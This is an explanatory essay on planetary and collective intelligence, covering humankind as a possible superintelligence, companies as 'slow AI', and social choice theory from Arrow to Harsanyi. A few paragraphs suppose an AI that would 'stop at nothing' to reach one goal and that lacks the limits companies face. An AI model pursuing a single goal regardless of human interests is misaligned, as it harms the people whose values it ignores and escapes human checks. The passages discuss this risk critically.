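Useful information in many organisms isn't necessarily knowledge held by the whole. Suppose a million bacteria are in separate sealed flasks, each with sugar at one end. If we scrambled their sense of direction, many would starve, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure the collection has a lot of semantic information. But it has no collective knowledge, because nothing passes between the flasks. Similarly, life on Earth would collapse if every organism lost track of its surroundings, but this might show only that organisms need what they individually know.

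Better evidence would be information about the planet that no single organism has and that changes what life as a whole does. Oxygen is the most promising example, because its level reflects the activity of countless organisms, and organisms all over the world respond to it. But we would still need to show that these responses help the biosphere to survive. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker also mention the fungi that live in the roots of about 80 per cent of land plant species and can link neighbouring plants. Such links might make a forest more of a unit, but they don't connect continents.

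Civilisation has a better claim to planetary knowledge, since scientists can measure the whole atmosphere and governments can act on the results. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker hesitate to count this because the decisions are local, but decisions would also be local in the mature technosphere they describe, which has no central authority. They answer that local interactions can produce global patterns, which then change how everyone behaves. If so, the ozone agreement seems to be a small case of planetary intelligence by their own standards, not just a step towards it.

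DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, cites the 2022 proposal but separates life from mind more sharply, treating gases such as oxygen as signs of life that can be produced without thinking. The paper proposes searching instead for "noosignatures", the lasting traces that minds leave, such as stone tools. One possible measure is the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object, since an object that takes many steps is unlikely to arise by chance. Complex molecules in living cells also take many steps, so the measure would have to distinguish minds from life in general. DeMarines hasn't yet applied it systematically to tools. Few astrobiologists seem to be working on such questions. At their largest conference in 2026, DeMarines counted 23 sessions on signs of life and none on intelligence.

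### Can a planet be clever and unsustainable?

Two of the five properties that Frank, Grinspoon and Walker attribute to planetary intelligence concern survival, although their 2022 definition doesn't mention it. Autopoiesis requires a system to maintain itself, and information counts as semantic only if it helps the system to last. Sustainability is therefore part of what they mean by intelligence. By this standard, working out the age of the universe adds nothing to humankind's intelligence unless it helps people to survive.

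This result is odd because we don't normally consider someone less intelligent for harming themselves; a brilliant chemist who smokes heavily is still brilliant. Without autopoiesis on the list, today's Earth would probably rank above the biosphere that preceded it, since it has everything that biosphere had plus satellites, libraries and people who can predict eclipses.

The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the Earth's history. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker associate the biosphere's maturity with the spread of oxygen, despite the harm it did. They could reply that the harm was part of a transition, and that people are now going through another one. But the last snowball glaciations came long after they think the biosphere matured. If civilisation's damage to the conditions it depends on counts against it, similar damage should count against the biosphere.

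Frank, Grinspoon and Walker openly want the idea to guide action as well as describe planets. A concept can do both, as "healthy" describes a patient's condition and also a goal for treatment. This works because doctors can measure blood pressure without first agreeing on what makes a good life. Planetary intelligence has no such measurements yet, and people disagree more about what a good future for the planet would be than about what good health is.

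Frank, Grinspoon and Walker recognise part of this problem. They ask for whom civilisation should be sustainable, since the people with the most power to change the planet are often not the ones most at risk. They also accept that what is best for a group may not be best for its members, and call planetary intelligence a moral question as much as a scientific one. But they don't say how to settle the moral question, and a brutal empire that kept the climate steady for a million years could have all five properties.

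Combining description with recommendation also weakens the main prediction Frank, Grinspoon and Walker make. They conjecture that civilisations need planetary intelligence to last a long time, so most of those we detect should have it. But if a civilisation has to maintain itself to count as intelligent, this is nearly true by definition. To make it a real prediction, we would need to measure how well civilisations gather and use knowledge about their planets, without considering whether they survive, and then check whether those that do it well last longer.

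## Whether humankind is already a superintelligence

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker judge a planet's intelligence partly by whether it sustains itself. We can instead judge humankind's intelligence only by the problems it can solve, whether or not solving them helps it survive. Some writers think humankind is already a superintelligence by that standard.

### Bostrom's three kinds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes three ways of greatly exceeding human ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far cleverer, as people are cleverer than other animals such as chimpanzees, which couldn't prove a theorem even with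 unlimited time.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to this part of the book, compares the first two kinds with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person, unless they thought of a clever way to share the work.

Humankind is clearly not a speed superintelligence, because large organisations tend to be slower than the people in them. In the guide's example, someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can react at once, but no faster than anyone else could. The company's own thinking went into the shop's procedures, which may have taken months or years to develop.

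If humankind is a superintelligence, it is most plausibly a collective one, but Bostrom's definition seems to rule this out. It requires a system to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, and humankind is itself a current cognitive system. Bostrom sets the threshold by the abilities of the early twenty-first century, but he accepts that today's humankind could be regarded as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago.

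Some readers have objected to a threshold that moves with the date. They argue that if something important happens when an AI reaches a certain level of ability, we might expect it to happen when an organisation reaches that level too. Bostrom's choice makes sense for his purpose, which is to ask what could overpower today's humankind. It is less useful for finding out what people gain by combining their efforts, which requires comparing humankind with one person.

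We still have to say which person we are comparing humankind with. Humankind easily outperforms an adult who grew up alone and never learned to speak. The gap is smaller if the person is the world's leading expert on the problem and has a library and a computer. But that expert is using the work of thousands of other people, so part of humankind's ability is on both sides of the comparison.

### The case that it is

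Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads work on technology and society at Google, writes that "humanity is already collectively superintelligent" and that individuals are only "smart-ish". The claim appears in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He says a typical city dweller probably can't explain how a flush toilet works. Lovelock had noted that hardly anyone could make a bicycle, and Agüera y Arcas cites a study in which most people could not correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they cycled often.

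Agüera y Arcas compares the growth of cities to what the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry call major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of animals from single cells. In these transitions, separate units join into a larger one that can reproduce only as a whole, the units divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who can walk into the jungle without tools and return three days later with baskets of food.

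Cities fit the second and third features well, since they have specialised jobs and written records, but they fit the first badly. New Yorkers rely on one another for food, yet they have children as couples and can move to Chicago, whereas a liver cell can't leave to join another body. Depending on others is also different from being intelligent together. Joining together has made city dwellers far more capable and, in one respect, more fragile. Agüera y Arcas warns that a nuclear weapon exploded in space could destroy most electronics in the United States and cause mass death, but would make no difference to the Pirahã.

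Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, and conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

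The scribe's ignorance doesn't show that the grain system was more intelligent than the people in it. A worker on an assembly line may not know what a part is for, but the engineer who designed the line does. We would need to find problems that the system solved and none of its people could have solved, such as how to share out food after an unexpected kind of harvest failure.

Evans and colleagues also draw on research into AI. They report that before answering a hard question, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out something like a debate between people with different points of view. This style appeared even though training rewarded only correct answers, and strengthening it made the models more accurate. These results are good evidence that argument improves reasoning. But each model is a single system, so they also suggest that one mind can get some of the benefits of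 a group by arguing with itself.

Writers on AI use "singularity" for a time when technology advances so fast that nobody can predict what comes next. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that this already happened in the nineteenth century, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. It transformed human life and created vast systems for processing information and controlling people, namely markets and modern bureaucracies.

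Shalizi agrees only partly with Agüera y Arcas, because he adds that these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He thinks even the word "purpose" makes them sound too human. So we can accept his account of history and still deny that history produced a superintelligence.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. In such an explosion, an AI would design a slightly better AI, which would design a better one still, until the latest version was far beyond human ability. Chollet argued that most intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation's books, computers, mathematics and other tools, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

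Chollet argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could achieve little, having no writing and few problems to practise on. In his view, civilisation is what improves itself, and creating superhuman AI would take countless people working over a long period. Because he thought no single person could do it, he expected that no single AI could design an AI more intelligent than itself. He added that civilisation had been improving itself for a long time, but only at a linear rate.

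Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky accepts that people need a culture to grow up in, but points out that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that didn't stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. He also rejects Chollet's claim that progress is linear, since the world economy has grown exponentially.

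His main reply is that civilisation's achievements don't establish the limits of a single system. Chollet's argument seems to need the premise that no single agent can get much further with a problem that civilisation has worked hard on. This is false for some problems. People had accumulated a huge amount of knowledge about the board game Go, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself.

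Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because it has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. People testing a new drug, by contrast, have to wait to see how it affects patients. Yudkowsky asks why we should expect a sharp difference between Go and more general problems. Progress in AI has since given his question more force. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that one company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue AI that improves itself.

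Chollet could reply that these systems learned from what people had written, and that people still guide much of their research. Agüera y Arcas similarly calls AI models compressed distillations of humankind's collective intelligence. This is a fair description of where their knowledge came from. But if we credit civilisation with whatever any person or machine within it does, it will always be at least as capable as its most capable part, and we learn nothing from the comparison about whether combining the parts added anything.

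### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

It is more useful to compare groups with individuals by type of work, as Yudkowsky does in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. He argues that companies are far better than any individual at work that divides into many parallel parts, but about as good as a capable person, and sometimes worse, at work that doesn't.

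Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a job has some steps that must follow one another and others that people can do at the same time:

time taken = hours of sequential work + (hours of divisible work ÷ number of people)

Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be split up among several people but the rest can. Ten people will finish it in 10 + 9 = 19 hours, and a thousand people in 10 + 0.09 hours, or just over 10. One person working ten times as fast would take 10 hours, slightly less than the thousand people, and no number of extra people will get the time below that.

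The formula leaves out communication overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares ways of organising AI agents, treats this overhead as growing with the number of agents multiplied by the number of debate rounds. Ten agents that debate for three rounds therefore have an overhead of 30, while an agent working alone has none.

Yudkowsky illustrates the two kinds of task with Go and aircraft. He thinks that in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would not have played Go much better than the best player on its staff, and so would have lost to the world champion. But he thinks Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could.

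He gives no figures for aircraft, though the claim is hard to doubt. Boeing's advantage may come mostly from having more hours, and only partly from its engineers thinking better together. If 5,000 engineers spend six years on an airliner, they put in 30,000 years of work, more than 700 times what one engineer can do in a 40-year career. The advantage is still real, since nobody lives for 30,000 years, but it is evidence of collective rather than quality superintelligence.

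Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. An employee can often see a better plan than the company's, and Yudkowsky writes that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". Prediction markets combine people's forecasts by having traders bet on what will happen and treating the prices as probabilities, but nobody has found a comparable method for combining strategies. Very few companies use prediction markets, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

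This part of his case rests on general impressions, and hindsight may exaggerate it. A company's 100,000 employees will hold many different opinions about strategy, and some will turn out to be right. This counts against the company only if someone could have identified the right opinions beforehand.

### Kasparov against the World

A chess game provides a more direct test. From June to October 1999, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played White against anyone who wanted to vote online. According to Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, more than 58,000 people from over 75 countries took part as the World Team. They had 24 hours to vote on each reply, and the team played the move with the most votes. Four players aged 14 to 19 served as coaches and recommended moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51 per cent of the voters voted to resign.

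Yudkowsky thinks this shows how badly people combine their intelligence. Kasparov alone beat a team with thousands of times as much brain matter, which Yudkowsky puts down to speech being a slow way to connect minds. Michael Nielsen draws almost the opposite lesson in *Kasparov versus the World*. No one on the team was as strong as Kasparov, and most were much weaker, yet together they played one of the finest games in the history of chess. Kasparov said he had put more energy into it than into any other game, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning.

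Voting worked, which is surprising given that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. One of Nielsen's readers explained that bad votes tend to be scattered across many moves. Suppose there are 30 possible moves, half the voters choose among them at random, and the other half split evenly between two good moves that the coaches recommend. Each bad move gets less than 2 per cent of the vote, while each good one gets more than 25 per cent.

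This explains how the team avoided terrible moves, but not how it found excellent ones. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, one of the coaches and the 15-year-old US women's champion. She read the team's online forum, corresponded with grandmasters and published a tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended. Another of Nielsen's readers puts her 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov. A player that much weaker would normally score about 9 to 15 per cent of the points against him.

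Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, describe how the team's coordination then broke down. At move 51, an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. At move 52, two other coaches backed a different move from Krush's, and hers lost. The team's 54th move lost the game in theory, although Kasparov didn't find the winning line in his first analysis afterwards. At move 58, a late email kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the team voted for a move that the analysts on the forum knew would lose quickly.

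The last of these mistakes clearly fits what Yudkowsky describes, since some members could see that the group was choosing badly. But a late email and a weak voting system caused it, not a limit on what people can work out together. Marko and Haworth also blame the lack of an official link between the forum, the coaches and the voters.

The contest was less one-sided than it looks from the number of players. Between 90 and 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, and a core of 10 to 20 people became the forum's regular and respected analysts. Kasparov had his own advisers and chess programs, and he could read the forum. One of Nielsen's readers, a tournament player, would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov at one move a day, because they could discuss their ideas. So the game may show what about 20 people can do with a good organiser, but it is weaker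 evidence about the value of adding 50,000 more.

Later games suggest that a bigger crowd helps only a little, if at all. In 2024, former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 people (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). The next year, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, drew with a crowd of 143,000 after 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). That game used a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Crowds can evidently play at close to a champion's level, but a superintelligent one should win easily, as today's chess programs do.

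### Small groups and large ones

Chess tests only one skill. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for something similar in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They asked whether some groups are better than others at many kinds of task.

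The researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks of varying difficulty. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people solved puzzles, negotiated, made moral decisions and brainstormed. In both studies, a single statistical factor, which the researchers called the "c factor", accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. It was not strongly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its cleverest member.

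The c factor also helped to predict how groups would do on a new task. In the second study, its connection with success at an architectural design problem was 0.36, where 0 means no connection, while the figure for the members' average IQ was 0.05. This fits the example of Krush and the World Team, where organisation mattered a great deal. But psychologists still disagree about how much of a group's ability comes from its members' intelligence.

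Even if Woolley and colleagues are right about the c factor, it is weak evidence that humankind is a superintelligence. They compared groups with each other, and a group can outperform the others yet do worse than its best member would alone. Groups of up to five people are also a poor guide to eight billion, most of whom will never meet.

Science is a closer match for humankind as a whole, because it has grown enormously and its members share their results. Using four lists of significant advances, a reader of *Superintelligence 5* calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The reader's explanation was that scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues produce.

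Such figures can be explained in other ways. Lists of great discoveries tend to have a limited number of entries, however many discoveries there are. Problems also get harder as people solve the easy ones. A physicist who replied to the comment had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments on it were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each one the physicist did afterwards was much more complicated than the last. The physicist also doubted that we could shrink science to its size in the 1700s and keep today's rate of progress. That seems right, and it suggests that adding scientists still helps, but by less and less.

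Humankind as a whole greatly exceeds any one person at tasks that people can divide up or build on over generations, such as designing an airliner or mapping the genome. These tasks cover so many subjects that humankind can reasonably be called "collectively superintelligent" compared with one person. But it falls short of Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains, because people gain little from combining their efforts on work that is hard to divide. A committee of a million people is unlikely to write a better novel than the best novelist, and it couldn't write one faster. Humankind's collective ability also doesn't settle whether it is a single intellect with preferences of its own.

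### Companies as "slow AI"

If large organisations already exceed individuals in some ways, they might show us what a superintelligent AI would be like. The science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross have made this comparison. In a BuzzFeed article, Chiang argued that when technology billionaires imagine an AI that will stop at nothing to reach its goal, they are really describing capitalism, and that runaway capitalism is the real danger to civilisation. Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to predict how AI on computers might develop.

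The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts much of the comparison, agreeing that both a company and a future AI might pursue one measure of success and neglect everything else that people value. For example, the people who run Facebook know that users enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on this.

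Alexander rejects the conclusion that fears about AI are therefore absurd. Stars and fusion power plants both release energy by fusing atoms, but it would be strange to infer that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one on Earth. One of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism, not about whether AI is dangerous. If so, Chiang's article gives us no reason to worry less about AI.

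A shared mechanism supports some inferences. Fusion releases a great deal of energy in stars, so we can expect it to do the same in a power plant. We can't infer that the plant would have to be enormous, because a star needs its size for gravity to hold it together, while a plant can use magnets. Similarly, companies are evidence that pursuing a single measure can harm whatever the measure leaves out, but they are poor evidence about anything that depends on being made of people.

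Yudkowsky lists several limits that companies have because they are made up of people. A company can't redesign its employees' brains or think faster than they do. Its employees have interests of their own, so even a tobacco company would struggle to hire people for a plan that would kill them all. It also has to deal with governments and rival companies whose people are just as clever. An AI might have none of these limits, so the fact that people have managed to live with large companies doesn't show that superintelligent AI would be safe.

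AI systems made of many agents complicate the comparison. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. Such a system has to divide its work and share information, so research on companies and other human groups may help predict where it will have difficulty. But a company that wants another good engineer has to find and train one, while an AI agent can make a copy that has all of the original's knowledge.

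## Whether a civilisation can hold preferences of its own

The crowd that played chess against Kasparov had a clear aim because nearly all its members wanted to win. The world's eight billion people share no such aim. If civilisation has preferences of its own, either it has them much as an animal does, or some procedure forms them from what people want.

### Society as an organism

Herbert Spencer made a detailed case for comparing society to an animal in *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 1*. He argued that societies, like animals and unlike crystals, develop more kinds of parts as they grow, and that these parts come to depend on one another. Ironworkers stop if the miners send no ore, just as the heart soon stops if the lungs do. An animal is also made up of living things. White blood cells crawl about and feed like amoebas, and some cells keep working for hours after the animal has died.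 The whole can also outlast its parts, as a firm may still trade under its founder's name after its whole staff has changed several times.

Cells touch each other and people mostly don't, but Spencer argued that language carries signals between people as nerves do within a body. He did think the separation affected where feeling could be located. Because cells stay in place, some can specialise in feeling while others lose it. People move around, and even those who do mechanical work need feelings to do it properly. Society therefore has no common seat of feeling, and Spencer concluded that "the society exists for the benefit of its members".

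This is a good reason to deny that society has a welfare apart from that of its members, but a weaker reason to deny that it has preferences, because a preference can guide behaviour without anyone feeling it. A company feels nothing, but it may still prefer one factory site to another. Spencer also did not think that an organism had to be tightly unified. Elwick's *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism* reports that Spencer often pictured an organism as a political assembly of body parts, each acting in its own interest.

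The comparison later fell out of favour, partly because it reminded people of totalitarian states. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, revived it by asking whether society makes its own parts, as a cell does. It seems to, since people and machines produce more people and machines. A single country doesn't fully qualify because it imports people, goods and ideas, so Heylighen concludes that only global society is self-contained enough. He argues that it is useful to model global society as an organism, without insisting that it literally is one. *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* lists a 1995 paper by Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell that concluded humankind was not yet a superorganism.

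A forest also makes its own parts, so this test can't show that society has preferences. Heylighen's argument about values is more relevant. He points out that every ethical system condemns murder and theft, and that people everywhere value health, friendship and safety. He considers whether countries might split into rival blocs, each a separate superorganism, but expects the less successful bloc to open up to the other, as happened at the end of the Cold War.

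He may be right about the values, but people can share values and still want incompatible things. Two tired passengers who value comfort will both want the last seat on the bus. People can also share values but rank them differently. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people who cared about both health and education disagreed bitterly about closing schools.

Jacob and Pourdavood (2024), in *Humanity as a planetary-scale organism*, compare humankind to an organism that is still developing. They mapped the spread of people, roads, undersea cables and mobile phones over roughly the past century. As population growth slowed, the number of connections kept rising, which reminds them of a young brain that first makes neurons and then connects them. But they accept that calling the result a living thing is speculative, and that it has no particular impulse to survive beyond those of individual people.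 They think it lacks a sense of self, and that this is partly why social media amplify particular groups instead of common interests. *Information-energy metasystem model* also describes humankind as a developing superorganism, and argues that today's institutions are inadequate for settling on a stable global goal. Both papers therefore describe something that might come to have preferences, and the resemblances they have found so far are mostly in growth and connectivity.

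### A vote that goes round in circles

Perhaps people could build a collective preference by voting. Suppose a council of three has enough money for a bridge, a library or a swimming pool.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bridge | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Bridge |
| Cara | Pool | Bridge | Library |

Ana and Cara prefer the bridge to the library, so the bridge wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the bridge. The council therefore prefers the bridge to the library, the library to the pool, and the pool to the bridge, so these votes don't rank the three projects consistently.

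The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering such cycles in 1785. Each councillor has a sensible ranking, but the council has no favourite, because a majority would prefer another option to any the council picks.

The council will still build something, and the order of the votes will decide what. If it first chooses between the bridge and the library, then votes between the winner and the pool, it will build the pool. If it starts with the library and the pool, it will build the bridge, and if it starts with the pool and the bridge, it will build the library. Someone who tried to infer the council's preferences from what it built would instead be seeing the influence of whoever set the agenda.

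### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every possible procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one, and asked whether any of them could meet five conditions:

1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
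4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
5. When the group compares two options, the only individual preferences that count are those between these two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least two people and more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

Many procedures produce a collective ranking every time. By Arrow's theorem, each of them must break at least one of the other conditions, some of which are open to question. People sometimes misread the theorem to mean that no group can ever have a collective ranking, and this mistake appears in writing about planetary intelligence.

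One such procedure is the Borda count, which gives each councillor's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the third none. The bridge, library and pool then get 3 points each, and a three-way tie is an acceptable ranking. But the Borda count breaks the fifth condition. Suppose Cara comes to prefer the bridge to the pool. The bridge now has 4 points and the library 3, so the council prefers the bridge to the library, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. This seems a fairly minor drawback if the council gets a ranking.

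We can also drop the first condition if we know something about what people want. Suppose the councillors are deciding how warm to keep their meeting room. Each has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that with preferences like these and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the middle voter's favourite, so if the councillors' favourites are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, they will settle on 20.

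The three building projects can't be lined up in this way (Morreau 2014, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Whichever project we put in the middle, one of the councillors likes it least. But preferences can change, and there is some evidence that discussing an issue brings people's rankings closer to the pattern Black described.

Arrow's theorem is also about procedures that must work for any set of preferences people might have. At any moment humankind has only one such set, and the theorem doesn't rule out combining it into a ranking. The economist Paul Samuelson defended an approach of this kind. This approach helps less with a civilisation that is supposed to remain a single agent for centuries, because people's preferences will change and the procedure will have to work for the new ones.

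### Judgements that don't fit together

An agent needs beliefs as well as preferences, and voting can make a group's beliefs inconsistent too. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit discusses three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

| | Did the trial use inadmissible evidence? | Did someone force the confession? | Should there be a retrial? |
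|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Every judge has applied the law correctly, yet a majority favours a retrial even though a majority also rejects each of the two grounds for one. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If the judges vote only on the retrial, the court will order one but have no reason for it that most of its members accept. If they vote on the two questions of fact and then apply the law, the court will refuse a retrial that two of its three members favour.

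In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if its procedures keep its judgements consistent. One such procedure is to vote on each reason and derive the conclusion from the results. The group's view may then differ from the views of all its members. Suppose the three members of a sailing club agree that they should buy a boat if, and only if, they can afford it, would use it and have somewhere to keep it. Each member doubts a different one of these reasons, so all three oppose buying. But each reason wins by two votes to one, so a club that votes on the reasons will buy the boat.

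Members can manipulate this procedure. If judge A votes insincerely that the confession was forced, judge B's vote makes a majority and the defendant gets the retrial that A wanted. The court has then officially accepted something that two of its three members don't believe. *Accounting for groups* raises a broader objection, based on how an international regulatory board reached its judgements. It argues that the board violated each of the formal conditions in List and Pettit's argument, in ways that we can easily explain by looking at its individual members.

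This is good evidence that some apparent group agents are just people dealing with one another, but not that all of them are. If I miss a mortgage payment, I can predict that the bank will write to me, even if I know nothing about who works there and half the staff left last month. By Dennett's standard of useful prediction, treating the bank as an agent works better than following its employees one by one.

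### A firm, a state and humankind

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out List and Pettit's three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, as beliefs do, and states that motivate it, as preferences do, and it must be able to process both and act on them. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can all be agents.

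A well-run firm meets the conditions fairly easily. It keeps accounts of what it owns and owes, its board chooses between projects, and its managers carry out the decisions. If the accounts show that the firm can't afford a plan, someone has the job of changing it.

A state does all this on a larger scale and less neatly. One ministry may subsidise coal while another pays people to install solar panels, and an election may reverse both policies. But people also change their minds and work against their own plans. A state's budget forces some choices between its aims, and its courts decide what to do when its laws conflict, so it seems reasonable to count the state as an agent, though a muddled one.

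Humankind meets the first condition on some subjects. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produces summaries of climate science that governments approve line by line, so there is something close to an official human view of the subject. The second condition is harder to meet, because governments have adopted shared goals through the United Nations, such as ending extreme poverty by 2030, but nobody has the authority to decide what the world should give up to achieve them. Humankind is weakest on the third condition, because it can act only through states, firms and individuals that are mostly free to refuse. The United Nations has its own staff and budget and may well be a group agent, but that doesn't make humankind one, just as having a residents' association doesn't make a street an agent.

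### Adding up what people want

Arrow's procedures could use only people's rankings of the options, not the strength of their preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi got a more encouraging result by using the gambles people would accept. Suppose Ana would be equally happy with the library for certain or with a gamble on a 90 per cent chance of the bridge and a 10 per cent chance of the pool. If we set her utility, or score, at 1 for the bridge and 0 for the pool, her utility for the library is 0.9.

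Harsanyi made three main assumptions. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in the way that the standard theory of rational choice requires. The group's preferences are consistent in the same way. And if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. He also took it that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, give or take a constant:

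group utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight that person gets, and so on. If we also assume that the group prefers one option to another whenever someone does and nobody prefers the reverse, we can make all the weights positive.

This can get the council out of its cycle. Here are some possible utilities that fit the councillors' original rankings, added up with equal weights.

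| | Bridge | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cara | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The council now prefers the library, mainly because Ana likes it almost as much as her first choice. But if we count Cara's utilities twice, the totals become 1.8, 1.9 and 2.2, and the pool wins. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify which weights to use. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and even people who disagree with him haven't agreed on how to measure whether a library matters more to Ana than a pool does to Cara. So the theorem describes what a group's preferences would have to look like if the group had any. It doesn't show that humankind has preferences, or which of the countless possible sets it would have.

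Some people also reject the second assumption. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that a group of this kind can't care about giving people a fair chance. If two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally, the formula with equal weights makes the group indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to one of them outright, though many of us would want the group to toss the coin.

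Differing beliefs cause a more basic problem. Suppose two countries both claim an island, and each is 90 per cent sure that it would win a war over it. For each country, peace is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −2. Each expects war to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so both prefer war to peace. But one of them would lose, so the total would be 1 − 2 = −1 whoever won. If the two countries count equally, a group consisting of both must prefer peace, however it estimates the odds, even though both its members prefer war.

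In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin showed that this is a general problem. If members differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, the only way for a group to respect every unanimous preference and have one consistent set of beliefs and values is to copy one member's preferences. It seems sensible to let the group override some unanimous preferences, since the two countries can't both be right about the war. But the group then needs some way of forming beliefs of its own, which raises the judges' problem again.

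### The ozone layer and the climate

Humankind has twice tried to act together to protect the atmosphere, with very different results. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it came into force in 1989, and every country has since ratified it. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally covered. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

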